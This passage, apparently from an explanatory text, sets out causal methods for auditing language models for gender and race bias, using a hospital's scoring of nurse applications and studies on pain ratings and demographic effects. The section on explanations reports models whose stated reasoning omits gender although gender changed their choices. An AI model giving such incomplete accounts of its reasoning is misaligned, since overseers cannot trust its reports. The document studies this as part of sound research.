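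The tester should remove impossible combinations but keep uncommon ones. Few men at Maria's hospital have taken three years off to care for a child, but a man who has could apply for promotion. Removing every unusual version of Mark would hide how the model treats such men.

The next check is for unintended changes. Gat and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise each feature of a review, and discarded rewrites in which a feature that should have stayed fixed had changed. Ravfogel and colleagues tested methods for altering one aspect of a model, including a method that steers its internal representation of gender. They gave the model the first few words of Wikipedia sentences, most of them unrelated to the alteration, and compared its continuations before and after the change, using the same random numbers. Even methods meant to be precise changed unrelated text, partly because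 a different word early in a sentence affects all the words after it. To limit this, a tester can ask a language model for only the lines that should change and paste them into the original.

Overall similarity between the original and rewritten texts is a poor measure of quality. In Hu and Li's tests on reviews, the method that preserved the most text scored 80 out of 100 for preservation but made the requested change in only 35% of cases, because it often returned the sentence unedited. Their own method scored 42 for preservation and made the change in 77% of cases. For a propagated edit, the tester should measure similarity only on the lines that gender does not affect. The tester should also compare the scores with those for paraphrases that alter as much text, because a propagated edit changes more words than a swap.

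Human reviewers can catch errors that these checks miss, but they need to see the causal graph. The three experts who rated 100 rewrites for Raghavan and colleagues all agreed on only 65, even with written criteria and worked examples. If two nurses disagree about whether Mark would have taken a break, the tester should find out whether they disagree about the rewrite or about why nurses take breaks.

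Finally, the tester can compare many rewrites with population data. Suppose the tester rewrites 1,000 women's applications as men's, and 5% of the rewritten applications include a career break. If staff records show that 20% of male nurses of the same ages and years of qualification took one, the rewrites exaggerate the difference between men and women.

Rewriting need not aim to make other features completely independent of gender. Hu and Li treated occupation as a confounder and wanted to remove its connection with gender. They trained a small model on biographies in which 95% of people had an occupation typical of their gender in the dataset. In newly generated biographies, the occupation matched the gender 85% of the time with an ordinary model and 62% with their method; 50% would mean no connection. A tester who believes that gender affects which jobs people take would keep the part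 of the connection that gender causes.

A set of rewrites can match the population figures even if individual rewrites are wrong. For example, the tester could give career breaks to the correct share of the rewritten men but choose the wrong men.

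## Measuring the separate paths in a language model

Average effects depend on how the model scores each length of career break and on how common each length is among men and women, so a tester who needs only averages doesn't have to decide which of the rewritten men took a break. The tester can get the scores by running the model on every combination of gender and break length, and take the frequencies from staff records.

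### Every combination of gender and career break

Suppose the hospital's model still deducts more for a woman's break than for a man's. The tester writes six versions of an application, combining two genders with three lengths of break, and gets the scores below. The last two columns show how common each length is among the hospital's nurses.

| Career break | Score as Mark | Score as Maria | Share of men | Share of women |
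|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70 | 67 | 80% | 20% |
| one year | 66 | 62 | 10% | 30% |
| three years | 58 | 52 | 10% | 50% |

Statisticians call this a crossed design. The six scores describe the language model, and another hospital that used the same model and prompt would get the same ones. The shares describe this hospital's nurses. Weighting the scores by the shares gives four averages:

| | With women's breaks | With men's breaks |
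|---|---|---|
| Application says woman | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| Application says man | 62.8 | 68.4 |

Giving the women men's names and pronouns raises their average by 4.8 points, which is the direct effect. Giving them men's breaks as well adds another 5.6, for a total effect of 10.4. Changing the break first would divide the total differently, as with Maria's four scores, into 7.0 points for the break and 3.4 for the label.

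Even the direct effect depends partly on the population. The gap between Mark and Maria is 3 points without a break, 4 with a one-year break and 6 with a three-year break. If the hospital's women took breaks as rarely as its men, the same model would have an average direct effect of only 3.4 points. Anyone who publishes a single figure for a model's gender bias is therefore assuming a particular mix of applicants.

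Staff records also contain confounders. If the male nurses are younger, they have had less time to take breaks, so the tester should compare men and women of the same age. The average score is then

Σ score(a, m, z) × P(m | a′, z) × P(z | women),

where the sum runs over all ages z and lengths of break m. Here a is the gender stated in the application, and a′ is the gender whose breaks the tester uses. The scores need no causal assumptions, because the tester sets every input. The shares do need one, because they show an effect of gender only if nothing else explains why men and women of the same age take different breaks.

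As in a rewritten application, the years of experience in each version must be consistent with the break. To separate a deduction for the break itself from one for lost experience, the tester can add a nurse who took no break but qualified eight years ago. This nurse has the same experience as Maria, so any difference in their scores comes from the break or the later qualification date.

### How many names and how many runs

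Each score in the table should be an average over several runs, because a language model's answers vary by chance. It should also be an average over several names, because "Maria" conveys more than gender. Repeating one name many times doesn't solve the second problem. Suppose that scores vary between names of the same gender with a standard deviation of 2 points, and between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 3. With K names and R runs of each, the standard error of the average is

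√(4/K + 9/(K × R)).

Running one name a hundred times gives a standard error of 2.0 points, while running ten names ten times each gives 0.7 points.

The choice of names may have affected one result in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). The study asked models to rate the pain of patients whose names suggested different races and sexes, using two names for each group. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. The average difference was 0.13 points on a ten-point scale when the White man was called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 when he was called Todd Walsh. If the study had used only Greg Baker, the result would have looked like a small, consistent bias against White men. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names, so they offer the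 choice of name only as a possible explanation.

They also tried to reduce chance variation by using the same random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices, for both versions of a prompt. This helped in some cases but made little difference in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, so testers should not rely on it in place of repeated runs.

The tester can average over names of the same kind, but should calculate the effects separately for names, labels and dialects because these can produce gaps in opposite directions. The tester should also compare each with its own paraphrases.

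### When the model supplies the mediators

So far every application has stated the length of the break. If a prompt leaves it out, the model may fill it in partly from the name, and then the model supplies the shares in the formula as well as the scores. Plečko developed a method for measuring these substitutions one at a time. He starts with survey data, where everything comes from the real world, and replaces it in three stages:

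1. The model receives a real person's race, age, sex, education and income, and supplies only the outcome, such as whether the person smoked marijuana in the past month.
2. The model supplies the education and income too.
3. The model supplies everything, including race, age and sex.

At each stage, he estimates the direct, indirect and spurious effects and compares them with those in the survey.

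He drew 8,192 people from each of three large US surveys from 2023. He used two of the surveys to compare Black or Hispanic people with White people, on marijuana use and on diabetes. He used the third to compare women with men on whether they earned less than $50,000 a year. Ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, wrote a short story about each person that included the missing facts. Another model extracted the facts from the stories. In a check of 140 story details, it agreed with a human reader on 96.4% of those the reader could determine.

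The table shows two of the effects at each stage, in percentage points with 95% margins of error. A positive number means a higher rate among Black and Hispanic people.

| What the model supplied | Direct effect on marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B | Indirect effect on diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (survey data) | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +2.7 ± 1.3 |
| the outcome | −1.8 ± 2.7 | +3.2 ± 1.3 |
| the outcome and mediators | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.1 ± 1.8 |
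| everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

Plečko concludes from the +4.3 that Gemma holds a stereotyped belief that Black and Hispanic people use more marijuana, even at the same education and income. The other rows support a narrower conclusion, because Gemma produced no clear difference when it was given people's real education and income. The positive effect appeared only when Gemma also made up those details. When it made up everything, the estimate was too imprecise to show a direction. The second row is therefore the relevant one for someone who gives Gemma complete profiles, and the third is relevant for someone who asks it to invent a character of a given race, age and sex.

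An audit that gives the model complete profiles can miss a problem. In the diabetes test, Qwen's indirect effect was close to the survey's when it received real values for the mediators (education, income, body mass index and exercise), but it was larger and had the opposite sign when Qwen invented the whole profile.

Across the three surveys, between 7% and 44% of a model's effects had the opposite sign from the real ones, depending on the model. Some of these reversals mean little because the real effect was close to zero. For example, the indirect effect of race on marijuana use was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.7. The direct effect of sex on income was much clearer, with women 10.4 points more likely than comparable men to earn less than $50,000.

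Models from the same developer were no more alike in their effects than chance would predict, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next. Part of the imprecision arises because Plečko sent each profile to a model only once, with the person's actual race, and estimated the effects by comparing similar people statistically. Where the model supplies only the outcome, a tester could send each profile twice, once with each race, and compare the answers directly. The method also doesn't cover inferences that run backwards along the causal graph, such as guessing someone's sex from their salary.

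### Removing some effects and keeping others

Okanović and colleagues use a similar approach to control what a language model writes. Their system, called Causally Fair Generation, is for requests such as a set of stories about job applicants that mention education, employment and salary. A user might want to remove the effect of sex on salary but keep the part that passes through education. The system works in five steps:

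1. It identifies which attributes the request states and which the model has to supply.
2. It estimates from survey data how these attributes go together in the population.
3. It obtains a causal graph, either from a library or from a language model.
4. It adjusts the data to remove the effects the user has chosen.
5. It draws a set of attributes from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story that includes them.

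The language model therefore writes the story without choosing the salary, so the system works with any model, including those whose developers keep the parameters secret. However, it does not change the model's own associations. The hospital could use the system to create test applications, but this would not stop the hospital's scoring model from deducting points for Maria's name.

The adjustment in the fourth step changes each attribute in causal order and keeps a person's rank among similar people. For example, it gives a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women a salary higher than 70% of comparable men earn. In his reply on demographic parity, Silva questioned the assumption that people keep their rank, and the result depends on this assumption for some choices of permitted path.

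The researchers tested the system with four models, using the same three surveys and an artificial population with known equations. Before removing any effects, they checked whether the generated stories reproduced the real gaps between groups. For the final attribute in each dataset, such as salary or diabetes, stories from ordinary prompts missed the real gap by an average of 4.1 to 10.3 points, depending on the model, while those from the new system missed it by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Putting the correct probabilities in the prompt and letting the model choose was unreliable, and its errors ranged from 1.7 to 12.4 points.

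They then removed effects without permitting any paths. The table shows the average size of each effect on the final attribute before and after.

| Effects removed | Effect measured | Before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | direct | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| indirect | indirect | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| spurious | spurious | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| all three | whole gap between groups | 6.56 | 0.54 |

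The results were similar for all four models, as expected, since none of them chose the attributes. For each model, at least 98.7% of the attributes extracted from the stories matched the ones the system had drawn. The results therefore mainly show that the adjustment works and that the models follow instructions.

The evidence that the system keeps permitted paths while removing forbidden ones is weaker. In the artificial population, being a woman lowers salary directly, through education, and through employment independently of education. The researchers permitted only the paths through education. When they asked the system to remove the other indirect effects, the indirect effect should have shrunk, but it rose from 6.96 points to 7.26. When they removed all the forbidden effects at once, the whole gap fell from 9.27 points to 4.15, which is closer to the expected result. The researchers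 acknowledge that their measure combines the permitted part of an indirect effect with anything the system failed to remove. A direct test would measure the path through employment separately.

The system also needs data on the right population. A national survey provides little information about the careers of nurses at one hospital. Someone still has to check the causal graph.

### Prompts aimed at different paths

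A hospital that can't retrain its scoring model can still change the prompt. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a prompt can reduce bias: discouraging the model from using gender, such as by telling it to ignore stereotypes, and encouraging it to reason from relevant facts. For example, when a sentence mentions a driver and a teacher, a model may connect "she" with the teacher because of a stereotype. To encourage reasoning from facts, Li and colleagues ask the model to consider which of the two possible situations is more likely in real life and base its answer on that.

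They also describe a more systematic way to encourage reasoning from facts:

1. Replace the social information in the question with neutral labels.
2. Ask the model this neutral question.
3. Record its answer.
4. Ask the original question again, with the neutral question and its answer included.

For Maria, the tester would first have the model score "the applicant", then show the model that score along with the original application. In experiments by Li and colleagues, their prompts reduced bias more than earlier debiasing prompts did.

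The causal paths that Li and colleagues study run through the model's internal representations of gender and of the relevant facts, whereas those in Maria's graph run through her career break and experience. Li and colleagues call a decision unbiased if it is statistically independent of the attribute. Neutral labels remove Maria's name but leave her three-year break, so women at the hospital could still score lower on average than men. The method would then fail Li and colleagues' own standard, even if the hospital thinks it fair to count experience.

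The crossed design can show which path a new prompt affects. If an instruction to ignore gender works as intended, the gap between Mark and Maria should shrink at every length of break, while the deduction for a man's break stays the same. If that deduction shrinks too, the instruction has also changed how the model treats breaks, which the hospital may welcome but did not ask for.

### A pain audit with the case held fixed

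Young and Matthews ran one of the largest recent tests of the direct path. In American hospitals, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients. Young and Matthews tested whether language models show the same pattern by presenting medical cases under eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. Either a label stated the patient's identity or a name suggested it, and only the pronouns changed to match. They compared the models' responses for each identity with those for a White man in the same case.

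In November 2026 the researchers tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The models included many open-weight ones, as well as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller than their developers' best models. All 24 configurations answered six cases the researchers had prepared, and 17 of the configurations also answered 50 cases written by a clinician.

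None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study. Six were significant under a less strict correction, which counted only the tests for the same configuration, outcome and type of cue. All six used explicit labels, not names, and favoured Black patients, who received a higher pain rating or more frequent offers of an opioid than White men.

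The evidence is strongest for the pain ratings, where the results on the clinician's cases rule out differences larger than about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The results for opioids are much less precise, because a yes-or-no decision gives less information than a rating. Across all comparisons on those cases, they rule out only differences larger than 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid or recommended the high dose. An earlier experiment with only six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

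Other features of the cases also made it hard to detect a difference in opioid offers. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for anyone else to receive one more often. The clinician's recommended answer was to offer an opioid in all 50 cases, so the test can't show how the models treat patients who should not get one. The answers differed far more between models than between patients. One model recommended the high dose to White men in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

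These results are good evidence that the models' pain ratings hardly respond to a stated race when the rest of the case is the same. They do not measure effects through mediators, because the design gives every patient the same symptoms, history and wording. In a real hospital, for example, race may affect what staff write down.

In Young and Matthews's first trial, the cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. The researchers removed the rating because a model that copies a number can't show bias when the number is the same for everyone. But if staff recorded lower ratings for Black patients than for White patients with the same injury, a model that copies the rating would reproduce the whole difference, even though changing the patient's race in the prompt would not change its answer.

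This is a realistic concern. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which half of a sample of White medical students and trainee doctors believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people, and those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. They also cite an audit in which mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led language models to make harmful changes to patients' emergency triage priority, although race itself did not.

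Suppose a mention of homelessness lowers the chance of getting an opioid by 20 percentage points for patients of every race, and appears in 15% of Black patients' notes and 5% of White patients' notes. The direct effect of race is zero, but Black patients are 2 points less likely to get an opioid because of what their notes contain. An audit that holds the case fixed would miss this difference. To measure it, a tester would run each case with and without the mention, for patients of each race, and count how often the mention appears in each group's real notes.

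### When the explanation cites only the career break

Many testers also ask the model to explain its answer. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, an explanation can be unfaithful because it is incomplete, meaning it omits something that influenced the answer, or because it is unsound, meaning it cites something that did not. The paper traces this line of work to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that social stereotypes sometimes influenced models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning.

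Matton and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. One was a 54-year-old man described as intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the older candidate in 26% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

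Those explanations were clearly incomplete. Both candidates kept their age, skills and character, so these facts alone can't explain why the choice changed. Explanations are harder to judge when the edit changes other features, or when the model fills in something the prompt leaves out. Suppose Maria scores lower than Mark, and the model's explanation mentions only her career break or says she has less experience. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on which path lowered her score.

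| What the tester changed | What lowered Maria's score | Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender only, with eight years' experience stated for both | gender itself | "less experience" | unsound and incomplete |
| gender only, with the same break stated for both | a larger deduction for a woman's break | "a three-year career break" | true but incomplete |
| gender only, with experience left out | a guess from her name that she has less experience | "less experience" | accurate about the guess, but omits its source |
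| gender and the break | the break alone | "a three-year career break" | faithful |

The crossed design can distinguish these cases. If the gap between Mark and Maria disappears when neither has taken a break, the model was treating the same break differently depending on gender. If the gap disappears when both applications state the same experience, the model was probably inferring experience from gender. If changing gender alone makes no difference, the break explains the whole change, and there was no effect of gender for the model's explanation to mention.

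The choice of edit can even reverse a faithfulness score. Matton and colleagues' measure, which the 2026 study adapts, is the correlation between how much the model's answers change when an editor alters a concept in the question and how often the model's explanations give that concept as a reason. The score is low if influential concepts rarely appear in the explanations.

Suppose a model scores nurses only by experience and always says so. If the editor changes only Maria's gender, her score stays the same, and the model's explanations correctly omit gender. If the editor also removes the break and raises her experience to eleven years, her score rises. A tester who records this rise as the effect of gender will conclude that the model is hiding gender's influence, although neither the model nor its explanations have changed. The 2026 study avoids this mistake by telling its editor to change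 only one concept.

That instruction creates its own problem when a phrase states two attributes. Suppose the editor changes "a gay man" to "a gay woman". The test counts any change in the answer as an effect of gender, so an explanation that cited only sexual orientation would look incomplete, even if the model was responding to the difference between gay men and lesbians.

The study's main proposal is to change the question instead of the explanation. After the model answers, a second model finds the concepts that the explanation did not give as reasons and removes them from the question. The first model then answers the shortened version. In a test where each question included a planted hint about the answer, this raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions designed to reveal social biases, the gains were smaller and less certain,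 from 0.62 to 0.82 for one model and from 0.78 to 0.79 for another.

If the explanation of Maria's score cited only her career break, this method would delete her name, pronouns and rugby team and keep the break. That would close the direct path from gender to the score and leave open the path through the break. The model's first explanation would in effect determine which paths are permitted, but the hospital should make that decision. If the explanation cited "maternity leave" instead, the shortened application would still reveal that Maria is a woman.

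The study acknowledges that it treats concepts as independent, so removing one may change the meaning of what remains. It suggests that future versions use a causal graph to choose what to remove. The graph would show that Maria's break depends on her gender, but someone at the hospital would still have to decide whether the break should count.
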